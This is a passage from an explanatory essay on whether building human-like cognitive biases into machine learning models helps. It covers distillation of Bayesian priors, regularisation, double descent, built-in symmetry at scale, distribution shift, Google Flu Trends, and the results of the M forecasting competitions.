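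McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point. The networks barely differed, with a perplexity of 19.67 for the distilled network and 19.75 for the ordinary one. But the prior favours repeated structures, and the distilled network coped better with sentences that contained them, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When McCoy and Griffiths removed such sentences from one set of grammar tests, the two networks' scores were almost identical, at 73.3 and 73.2 per cent. A general tendency towards simpler solutions would not obviously produce gains on these sentences in particular, so the content of the bias seems to have mattered.

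In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a Bayesian prior. A prior keeps influencing a learner throughout training, but distillation only changes the starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the data when the samples were small. When Well and colleagues extended the training to 55 passes, the network overfitted.

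They also object that the scoring considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings it reached 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number. Distillation still speeds up the learning of common strings, but a designer who needs the network to learn the rule itself can't rely on it.

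McCoy and Griffiths suggest taking target biases from Bayesian models of human cognition, but they note that researchers disagree about which biases guide human language learning. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* describes a method that learns a prior over a network's weights from a collection of data sets instead of taking it from human cognition.

### Dropout and early stopping as cognitive biases

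Fabi and Hagendorff argue that engineers already use cognitive biases without recognising them as such. Their examples include early stopping, which ends training before the network fits its data as closely as it could, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They compare early stopping to the limited time people have, and suggest that it leaves a network with average concepts, similar to stereotypes. If calling these techniques cognitive biases does more than rename them, it should lead to predictions that the theory of regularisation does not make.

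The comparison works best for early stopping. Suppose training adjusts a single weight, and each step closes a tenth of the gap between its current value and the best fit to the data. After t steps the weight has covered a fraction 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the original distance, which is 52 per cent after seven steps. Stopping there has almost the same effect as halving the delivery company's estimate. The starting value is the target, and stopping sooner pulls the estimate more strongly towards it. A person who starts from an anchor and adjusts too little also stops partway between a starting value and the value that best fits the evidence.

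However, people stop thinking and developers stop training for different reasons. On the resource-rational account, a person stops when further thought would take more time and effort than it is worth, so people should think for longer when thinking is easier. Developers usually stop when the error on held-back data begins to rise, even if more training would use no extra resources. Regularisation theory predicts that the best time to stop depends on the noise and the amount of data, but the theory is incomplete for complicated networks. Well and colleagues point out that the proof linking early stopping to a Bayesian prior covers linear regression under specific assumptions, and that a fixed number of training passes may be badly chosen.

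The cognitive label is misleading for dropout. The network ignores different units at each training step, but the trained network uses all of them, unlike take-the-best. In linear regression, randomly switching off each input half the time and doubling it otherwise adds a penalty to the average squared error, equal to the sum of (weight × input)². If two cues always equal 1, giving one a weight of 1 and ignoring the other adds a penalty of 1, while giving each a weight of ½ adds a penalty of only ½. Dropout therefore discourages the reliance on one cue that defines take-the-best.

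Fabi and Hagendorff make one suggestion that researchers could test separately, which is to let the take-the-best heuristic select a network's input features. They expect this to work where cues overlap and differ in importance. A suitable test would compare the heuristic with an ordinary method of feature selection.

### A fair trial

In the spam filter example, a better test would compare four versions of naive Bayes: one with no addition, one with additive smoothing, one with the human biases, and one with the reverse of those biases, which would give rare words more weight than plain naive Bayes does. Each version needs an adjustable strength and the same number of tuning attempts. The experimenter should repeat the tuning at every sample size, from perhaps 40 messages of each kind to 900, because the best strength of smoothing changes as data accumulate.

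If the human version beat the plain filter but not the smoothed one, smoothing would be the simpler choice. If the reversed version did just as well, the direction of the skew would not explain the gain. The case for copying people would be much stronger if, on several kinds of data, the human version beat the smoothed filter and the reversed one did worse. McCoy and Griffiths made part of this comparison, since their two networks had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in the distillation. A third network, distilled from a prior that favoured long definitions, would have been the reversed version.

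The experimenter must also limit the number of candidate biases or correct for the number tested. If someone tested 200 useless biases at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, about ten would appear to work. Choosing the bias and its predicted benefit before the trial avoids this, and psychology could supply a few well-described candidates.

### Biases that systems learn from people

Systems that learn from human text or human labels can acquire human biases without anyone intending it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which 50 people judged whether the faces in a display were on the whole more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the displays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that response for 65 per cent of new displays. When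 trained on correct labels, the same classifier was right 96 per cent of the time and showed no such tendency.

A classifier can amplify a small bias by being more consistent than people. If people label ambiguous displays sad 53% of the time, a classifier that always outputs the more likely label will label them all sad. This is Friedman's threshold effect, in which lower variance can increase the error rate.

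*Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* presents a method for correcting the cognitive biases of the people who label training data. Models trained on the corrected labels consistently improved. Both results concern errors in the labels, which change what a system is learning to predict. They are evidence against assuming that human biases are harmless, but a bias in the learning method, such as the one in the spam filter, could still help when the labels are correct.

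Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate Bayesian updating rather than human habits. Bayesian updating is the normative rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and base-rate neglect, one of the human biases on Fabi and Hagendorff's list, departs from it. The models acquired a general ability to reason about probabilities.

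## Checking whether the skew still helps with more data and larger models

A trial at one sample size cannot show whether a skew will still help with more data. When the new route saved 2 minutes, halving the delivery company's average lowered the error with four test days but raised it with 400. The company had fixed the strength of the skew in advance, but a designer can also build in an assumption that the data gradually override. The choice between these approaches matters more as a system grows.

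### Three ways to build an assumption into a network

Suppose a lender believes that a higher income should never raise an applicant's estimated risk of default. The lender can build this belief into a neural network in three ways:

- With a hard constraint, the lender designs the network so that no setting of its weights can break the rule.
- With a penalty, the training program compares invented pairs of applicants who differ only in income, and adds to the training error whenever the richer one gets the higher risk.
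- With altered training data, the lender copies the records of people who repaid, raises the incomes in the copies and keeps the outcomes.

Convolution, the standard building block of many image-recognition networks, is a hard constraint. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in total. Suppose the first layer of a network turns the image into 16 maps of the same size, each showing where a pattern such as a vertical edge appears. Together, the maps contain 16,384 numbers. The number of weights the layer needs depends on what the designer assumes.

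| Assumption | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| None: every number in the maps depends on the whole image | 16,384 × 3,072 = 50,331,648 |
| Each number depends only on the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around its position | 16,384 × 27 = 442,368 |
| Each map also uses the same 27 weights at every position | 16 × 27 = 432 |

The last row is a convolution. Sharing the weights builds in a symmetry called equivariance. If an object in the image moves left, its marks on the maps move left by the same amount.

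*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a softer version. The designer keeps all 50.3 million weights, but penalises the 49.9 million that a convolution would leave out and any differences between weights that a convolution would share. A very strong penalty turns the layer into a convolution, while a weak one lets it depart from a convolution where that fits the data better. The designer could instead leave the layer unrestricted and train it on shifted copies of each image.

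Maier, Köstler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* that a penalty acts only during training, so nothing guarantees that the finished network will follow the rule on a new case. When part of a calculation is already known, such as the geometry of a scanner, they prefer to build it into the network as a fixed step. They report that each known step lowers the upper limit on the network's error and reduces the number of weights to learn.

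### Assumptions that fade and assumptions that stay

The delivery company could replace its fixed halving with a penalty. It would then choose the estimate that minimises

sum of squared errors on the test days + 4 × (estimate)².

With n test days, the solution is the total saving divided by n + 4. The company therefore keeps half of the plain average after four days, three quarters after 12 and 99 per cent after 400. The table shows the expected squared error when the planners are badly wrong and the route really saves 10 minutes.

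| Test days | Plain average | Always halved | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 25.33 | 7 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 25.01 | 0.05 |

Both skews do equally badly at first, but the penalty does almost no harm in the long run. It has exactly the same effect as adding four invented test days with a saving of zero, and the real days eventually outnumber those four.

This fading depends on minimising the sum of the errors, but many training programs minimise the average error per example. If the company minimised the average squared error plus 1 × (estimate)², it would halve its estimate at every sample size. To make the assumption fade, it would have to reduce the penalty's weight in inverse proportion to the sample size. Similarly, a fixed number of invented loan records loses influence as real records accumulate, but adding five altered copies of every new record keeps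 the assumption at full strength.

### Double descent

Larger models raise a separate problem for the argument from variance. Engineers routinely train networks that can fit every training example exactly, and these networks often predict well. On the textbook account, a larger model has less statistical bias and more variance, so test error falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve as model size increases. If so, the designer of a very large network would have a strong reason to restrain it.

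Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how test error changes as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training data exactly. They trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Its first layer computed fixed random features of each image, and training adjusted only the weights on those features. As they added features, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit all 10,000 images and was useless for recognising new ones. With still more features, the error fell again, below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

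A small example shows how the second fall can happen. Suppose a model estimates how many degrees the temperature is above average from a weighted sum of thermometer readings, whose random errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. It has one training day, when the true figure was 2 degrees. If there is a single thermometer and it read 0.1 that day, the only weight that fits the day exactly is 2/0.1 = 20. On a new day, the true figure is 1 degree and the thermometer reads 1.5, so the model predicts 30.

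With 100 thermometers, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training day exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squared weights spreads the weight over all the thermometers, so their errors mostly cancel. If the training procedure picks this set, the prediction for the new day is usually between 0.3 and 0.7 degrees. It is too low on average, because preferring small weights is a form of shrinkage, but it is far better than 30. Wilson reproduces double descent in a linear model with features of this kind, each equal to the answer plus random noise.

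The peak therefore occurs where the model is just flexible enough to fit the data in only one way. Belkin and colleagues gave the same explanation for their own model. Beyond the peak, adding features made it possible to fit the digits with smaller weights, which gave smoother functions. When they fitted curves to ten points as an illustration, the overall size of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

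Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern image and translation networks. It was strongest when some of the training labels were wrong, but it also appeared in some tests with clean labels. The error could also rise and fall again while a single network was being trained. For some sizes of translation network, 18,000 training examples gave worse results than 4,000, because the network could only just fit the larger sample.

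Double descent does not always occur either. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* notes that it appears in networks trained without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that studies of how language models and vision networks improve with size generally do not find it. When the data set is very large, a network may also be too small to reach the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting a million images in a thousand classes exactly might take a billion weights, more than many image networks had at the time. They thought the U-shaped curve was still the better guide in such cases.

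The peak in test error can mislead a designer who is testing a skew. Almost any restraint will look helpful in a network that can barely fit its data, because the restraint moves the network away from the peak. Using a larger network or ordinary early stopping might have the same effect without the skew.

### Bias and variance in wide networks

Test error alone cannot show whether variance falls in large networks. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues measured variance by training networks with one hidden layer at many widths, using 50 resampled training sets for each width. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training images.

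They then separated the variance due to the training sample from the variance due to the random starting weights, which lead to different networks even when the data are the same. Variance from the starting weights fell steeply in wide networks, while variance from the sample rose slowly and levelled off. The older theory describes variance from the sample, which did rise, so the finding departs from that theory less than it appears to from the total variance. But the rise stopped, and a developer can remove most of the variance from the starting weights by averaging several networks, without any skew.

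In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained an image-recognition network at widths from an eighth to four times the standard, using 25,000 images for each copy. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Total error fell throughout because bias was much larger than variance. When they added wrong labels to the training set, variance became large enough to produce double descent. Deeper networks also had less bias, but they had more variance.

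These measurements show that error does not always follow a U-shaped curve as models grow. The decomposition of squared error, which Yang and colleagues used to obtain the measurements, still holds, and models still need an inductive bias. The thermometer model predicts sensibly only because its training procedure selects small weights. A procedure that selected large weights could fit the training day equally well and predict almost anything.

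But they do weaken the argument for adding a skew to a large network. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, most of the error was statistical bias. A skew that adds bias to reduce variance would have helped little there, unless it happened to offset the network's existing bias.

### Soft preferences

Wilson concludes from such results that "trade-off" is a misnomer, since some models have both low bias and low variance. He recommends very flexible models with a soft preference for some solutions, much as Goldblum and colleagues recommended a mild preference for simplicity. One of his arguments uses a guarantee in which the designer gives each possible rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one. If n is the number of independent training cases, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent,

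error rate on new cases ≤ training error rate + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln 20) / (2n)).

With 10,000 cases, the last term is 2.2 percentage points for a rule with a weight of one in a thousand and 2.9 for a rule with a weight of one in a million. A designer who wrongly considers the true rule a thousand times less likely therefore weakens the guarantee by only 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points with a million cases. A hard constraint gives the excluded rules a weight of zero, so the system can't select them however much data it has.

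Wilson also cites experiments with residual pathway priors, a method he helped develop that turns hard constraints into preferences. A soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as a strict rule on molecules, whose properties do not depend on their orientation. When the data had only an approximate symmetry or none, the preference did much better. In another study he cites, trained vision transformers, which lack convolution's strict symmetry, sometimes responded more consistently to shifted images than trained convolutional networks did. Convolutional networks are less consistent in practice than in theory because they process images at a limited resolution.

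This is a good argument for soft preferences when the designer is unsure of an assumption, as designers of human-like skews usually should be. The argument is weaker when the assumption is certainly true, because there is no error to correct and the network may use data and computing power to learn what the designer already knew.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) doubts that built-in knowledge helps at all in the long run. He reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then computing power becomes cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. In chess, massive search beat programs based on human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of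 words and the vocal tract.

Sutton mainly argues against building "how we think we think" into AI systems, which is close to what Fabi and Hagendorff propose. He would expect any advantage of human biases on small samples to disappear as data and computing power grow. However, his essay is an interpretation of history based on examples he chose.

Critics reply that the successful general methods contain human ideas too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives convolutional networks as an example in his reply to Sutton, according to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022). In his essay, Sutton lists symmetries among the things that designers should not build in, yet he says that modern vision systems use convolution "and certain kinds of invariances" and perform much better. Convolution is a symmetry assumption, so the lesson must be that some kinds of structure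 are worth building in and others are not. Sutton gives only a partial test for telling them apart, which is whether the structure makes it harder to use more computing power.

His argument also assumes that data will not run short. In cell biology, experiments are expensive and measurements noisy. Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, report that models with explicit biological knowledge generalise well from scarce data there but often struggle to scale to larger data sets. Such models also depend on the quality of that knowledge. Cells switch many proteins on and off by attaching phosphate groups to them, and more than 95 per cent of the recorded attachments have no known function. A model restricted to attachments with known functions would leave out most of the system.

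### Images and proteins

Image recognition seemed to support Sutton's view. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image into patches and learns from data how to relate them, with much less built-in structure than a convolutional network. When trained on 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

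The result shows that convolution helps less as data grow, but not that it becomes a handicap. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar computing power. At that scale, the choice between the two designs seems to matter little for accuracy.

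Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold also moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, had a component whose calculations gave the same result for every orientation of the protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, instead learns to handle different orientations by training on randomly rotated examples. The two versions differ in many other ways, so the change doesn't show how AlphaFold 3 would have performed with the symmetry built in, although many engineers took it as evidence that built-in symmetry is unnecessary at scale.

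### Whether exact symmetry pays at scale

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison. The task was to predict how solid objects move when they fall and collide. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that has this symmetry built in but is otherwise as similar as they could make it.

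In the first experiment, they gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the computing power used for training by a factor of a thousand. The symmetric network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every level. In the second, they held computing power constant and varied the amount of data. The symmetric network's advantage grew as data became scarcer, but disappeared when the ordinary network trained on randomly rotated copies of the data for thousands of passes.

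So altered training data made up for scarce data, but the symmetric network kept an advantage when data were plentiful and computing power was the limit. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured computing power by counting arithmetic operations, and the symmetric network ran less efficiently on their hardware. Two networks with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which could cancel the advantage in practice.

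Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. For each kind, the error was roughly proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is the computing power and γ measures how fast the error falls as C increases.

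| Network | How it handles rotation | γ | Error reduction from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple directions | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

The researchers also tried a penalty, by training the unconstrained network on each molecule and five rotated versions of it. This left γ unchanged and required six times as much computation, so the error at a given level of computing power was almost 30 per cent higher. The rotated copies helped when the researchers cut the data to 1 per cent and repeated it 100 times, because they prevented overfitting. Even then, eSEN's advantage kept growing with computing power.

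This is the strongest evidence here against leaving a network to learn a known symmetry from data, but symmetry does not explain all the results in the table. The last three networks all respect rotation, so the large differences between them must come from something else, such as how much detail they keep about the arrangement of the atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh worked at academic scale and tested only one kind of penalty. They also acknowledge that others, including a team that published in 2025, have obtained good results on the same kind of task without built-in symmetry. Some of those networks were first trained on a different task, removing artificial noise from molecular structures, an approach Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test.

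These results do not count in favour of human cognitive biases. The laws of physics are the same in every direction, so building in rotational symmetry rules out only wrong answers. It can reduce variance without adding statistical bias, and more data cannot prove it wrong. Anchoring and other cognitive biases are at best roughly right in some settings, so at a fixed strength they may leave an error that remains however much data is added.

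### Learning curves with and without the skew

A designer can find out how long a skew will stay useful by training the system with and without it on different amounts of data:

1. Set aside a test set and use it for every comparison.
2. Draw training sets of increasing size from the remaining data, for example 500, 1,000 and 2,000 records.
3. Train both versions several times at each size, with new samples and new starting weights.
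4. Plot the average test error of each version against the number of records.
5. Repeat the comparison with a smaller and a larger network, in case the first one was close to the double-descent peak.

Suppose a lender with 2,000 training records gets the first three rows of the table below, where error means the average squared error of the predicted default risk.

| Training records | Error without the skew | Error with the skew |
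|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| 2,000 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| 3,000 (forecast) | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.152 | 0.155 |

The skew reduces error at every size the lender can test, but the reduction shrinks from 0.020 to 0.002. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) gives a formula the lender can use to forecast the error at larger sizes. It treats expected squared error as a constant, made up of squared bias and noise, plus a variance term proportional to 1/n. The rows fit 0.150 + 20/n without the skew and 0.154 + 8/n with it. The curves cross where 12/n = 0.004, at 3,000 records. If the lender gains 1,000 records a year, the skew will stop helping after about a year.

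Variance may not fall exactly as 1/n in practice, so the lender should treat the crossing point as a rough estimate. The lender should also run the comparison twice, once with the skew at a fixed strength and once with the strength retuned at every size. If the tuned strength falls towards zero as the records accumulate, the skew is only making up for a shortage of data. If it stays high and the skewed version still performs better, the assumption behind the skew is probably close to the truth, or the skew is offsetting some other fault in the network.

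Forecasts far beyond the data are unreliable. The curves that Brehmer and colleagues fitted have exponents of 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the symmetric one, so the ordinary one would eventually catch up. Extrapolated, the curves cross at about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a hundred million times more than the largest experiment used. But the margins of error on the two exponents overlap, so the true curves may never cross.

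## Testing the skew in a changing environment

A learning curve shows how long a skew will stay useful if new records come from the same source as the old ones. Fabi and Hagendorff expect biases to help most when the source changes, because complex models rely inflexibly on large amounts of past data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it.

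### What the decomposition leaves out

The bias-variance decomposition averages over samples from one unchanging source, so it gives no guarantee once conditions change. Suppose the delivery company tests its new route on four days, when the true saving is 2 minutes. The city then changes its traffic lights, which changes the true saving. The variance of the company's estimate stays the same, because it depends only on the test days, but the bias is now measured against the new saving.

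| True saving after the change | Error of the plain average | Error if halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (no change) | 4 | 2 |
| 0 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 68 | 82 |

Halving the average helps if the new saving is below 3 minutes and does harm if it is above. The four test days contain no information about which will happen.

*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when a lender starts getting more applications from young people. In predictive shift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as when people with the same income and credit history become more likely to default.

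Covariate shift can turn a harmless simplification into a serious error. Suppose the delay on a road, in minutes, is 10 times the square of the traffic, measured in thousands of cars per hour. If the training days have between 0 and 1,000 cars per hour, the best straight line is never wrong by more than 1.7 minutes. At 3,000 cars per hour, the same line predicts a delay of 28 minutes, but the true delay is 90. A very flexible model might do just as badly, since it has no data on heavy traffic either. A designer who knew that delays grow with the square of the traffic could build that into the model, which would then be right in both light and heavy traffic.

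### Four kinds of difficult environment

Fabi and Hagendorff recommend cognitive biases for environments that are uncertain, complex and rapidly changing. These difficulties often occur together, but they give different reasons for or against a skew:

- In a complex environment, many factors affect the outcome, often in combination. A simple model leaves some of them out, which adds statistical bias. With enough data, complexity is a reason to use a more flexible model.
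- In a noisy environment, a skew cannot make future outcomes less random, but it can reduce the variance that noisy training data cause.
- In a data-poor environment, the main problem is variance, which shrinkage can reduce.
- In a shifting environment, old records describe conditions that no longer hold. More of these records will reduce the variance, but the error due to the change will remain.

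One of Brighton's examples shows how easily the effects of scarce data can be mistaken for the effects of change. A burglar in Baltimore County committed 15 burglaries while living at one address. Brighton compared two ways of predicting the address from the crime locations: taking their average position, and using a formula for how the probability of a crime falls with distance from home. With all 15 locations, the formula was almost exactly right and the average position was about 1.5 km off. With fewer than nine, the average position was closer, because its much lower variance more than made up for its bias. This is a good example of the trade-off, although it involves a single offender. The burglar did not move house, however, so it gives no evidence that a biased method predicts better when the environment changes.

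### Forgetting old data

Suppose roadworks are spreading along the delivery company's old route, so the true saving from the new route rises by half a minute a day. The company measures the saving every day, with a noise variance of 16, and estimates today's true saving by averaging the last k measurements, including today's. The variance of this average is 16/k. On average, the measurements are (k − 1)/2 days old, so the estimate is too low by 0.5 × (k − 1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore

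16/k + (0.5 × (k − 1)/2)².

| Days averaged | Variance | Squared bias, rise of 0.5 a day | Error, rise of 0.5 a day | Error, rise of 2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 226 |

The best window is five days for the slow rise and two days for the fast one. If the roadworks speed up and the company keeps averaging five days, its error rises from 4.2 to 19.2, which is higher than the error from using today's measurement alone.

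Ignoring old data here lowers statistical bias and raises variance, even though psychologists may call a preference for recent information a recency bias. The company would be doing the opposite of accepting statistical bias to reduce variance. If the true saving were constant, the error would be 16/k, and discarding old measurements could only increase it.

The company could also keep the old measurements and model the change. If it fits a straight line to the last 16 days and uses the line's value for today as its estimate, the expected error is about 3.6 whether the saving rises slowly or quickly. This beats every average in the table, with more data and a more flexible model. But the method assumes a steady rise. If the saving is constant for weeks and then jumps by 10 minutes overnight, the expected error on the first day is about 63 for the line and 67 for the five-day average, but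 still 16 for today's measurement alone. The best method depends on how the environment changes, so the general advice to favour recent data is not enough to choose one.

### Google Flu Trends

Fabi and Hagendorff cite infectious disease forecasting as a case in which a simple heuristic beat a complex system, Google Flu Trends. The system used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits related to flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates for the following year had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, but in 2009 it missed the swine flu outbreak. Google then expanded the model to about 160 variables, and between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed it in 2015.

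*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single observation, predicting that flu's share of doctor visits this week will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the average error was 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The official figures are revised after publication, so the researchers repeated the test with the figures first published, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had. The average error was then 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

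The rule clearly won, but the reason is less clear. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that it adapts faster to change and that it has zero variance because it has no parameters to estimate. The second explanation holds only if last week's figure is treated as an input, in which case any chance error in the figure counts as bias. If the figure is treated as training data, as in the roadworks example, the one-observation rule has more variance than any longer average. The total error is the same either way. A single week probably works well for flu because the national figure covers so many doctor visits that it contains little noise.

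Distribution shift explains Google's failures better than variance does. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that flu peaked in winter throughout the training years, whereas swine flu spread in summer. They add that news reports may have led healthy people to search for flu. A larger sample from 2003 to 2007 would have reduced the model's variance, but it would not have contained a summer pandemic.

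The economist Jennifer Castle warns in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) against confusing simplicity with adaptability. The flu study supports this distinction. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried an equally simple rule that used the figure from the previous year's season, but it missed swine flu and had an average error of 0.73 points. A regression on last week's figure, with two parameters updated every week, did about as well as the one-observation rule, and slightly better on the first-published figures, with an error of 0.24. Recent data seems to have mattered more than having no parameters.

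Katsikopoulos and colleagues report in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) that Castle also proved a result favouring the one-observation rule. If the mean of a series shifts and the forecaster does not notice, the rule has an expected bias of zero in the next period, while the model that was optimal before the shift is biased. Suppose the best forecast for a series has been halfway between its latest value and its long-run average of 10. If the series moves to a new average of 20, this method will predict about 15, but the one-observation rule will predict about 20.

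Ben Taieb and Taylor object in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that the flu study used a single time series and few rival methods, and did not test probability forecasts. The rule did beat Google Flu Trends in most weeks in all ten regions of the United States, which partly answers the first point. A more important limitation is that the rule used last week's official figure and Google's model did not. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues tested a model that combined Google Flu Trends with past official figures. Its average error was 0.23 points, against 0.31 for past official figures alone and 0.49 for Google Flu Trends alone. The searches therefore contained useful information that the one-observation rule does not use.

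Later flu forecasts also show that the rule can be beaten, though not easily. In FluSight, a US project in which research teams forecast flu hospital admissions, the baseline forecast repeats the latest figure. Six of 23 models beat it in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did the next season.

### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began more than 45 years ago, compare forecasting methods on data the entrants have not seen. According to INSEAD Knowledge, simple methods did well in the first three, but sophisticated ones had a significant advantage in the fourth, M4, which used 100,000 time series.

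*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of six entries based purely on machine learning was more accurate than a simple combination of statistical methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted version of the rule that repeats the last value. But the winner was a hybrid with an error almost 10 per cent lower than that of the combination. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how it combines a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Fabi and Hagendorff cite Smyl's paper among the evidence that complex models are not clearly superior in forecasting, but it is better evidence for combining a complex model with a simple built-in structure, which here came from statistics and not from psychology.

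The results of M5 were much more favourable to machine learning. Entrants used over five years of daily sales data from ten Walmart stores to forecast sales of 3,049 products in each store for the next 28 days. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports that all of the top methods were pure machine learning, and that the winner's error was 22.4 per cent lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. The winner, an undergraduate with little knowledge of forecasting, averaged six models for each series. Averaging reduces variance without a skew. Almost all the leading entrants also trained their models on many products at once, which made up for the limited data on each one.

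The simple benchmark still beat 92.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, adds that even the winner was more accurate than the benchmark on only 58.5 per cent of the series. On average, the top 50 teams reduced the error by 40 per cent for total sales, but by only 3 per cent for individual products, whose daily sales are erratic. The small gain for individual products does not show that they need a biased model, because no method can predict the random part of their sales. Kolassa also suspects that Walmart's sales suited the benchmark, since Walmart relies less on special promotions than most retailers.

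M6 was a live test on financial markets, where conditions can change and there is little predictable pattern. For twelve periods of four weeks in 2022 and early 2023, entrants gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would finish in each fifth of a ranking. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20 per cent. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues report in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) that only 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the start beat it overall, and only three beat it in every period. An equal forecast is an extremely strong assumption that uses no data, so this result supports a fixed rule. However, many teams stopped updating their forecasts. In the last period, only 28 per cent of the forecasts were new, while all five winners of the forecasting prizes had updated theirs every time.

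Recent research has concentrated on foundation models for forecasting, which learn from large collections of time series and then forecast new series with little or no further training. Their inductive bias therefore comes from other series, which helps when the new series is too short to train a complex model. Results vary widely. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks, repeating the previous season's values beat five open-source foundation models. But Towards Data Science reports that another foundation model, t0-alpha, had about half the error of this rule on the same benchmark.

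Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how well such models will do on new data, because their training data can overlap with public test data. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) therefore tests them on new series, and notes that a simple model based on a series' own past values can be competitive on several tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) warns that differences between scores on existing benchmarks may be due to chance. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, point out that paying to deploy such a model doesn't guarantee that it will beat XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. A company choosing a forecasting method in 2026 still has to test the simple rules itself, but it can't assume that they will win just because its market is uncertain.

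### Skews that fail at another site

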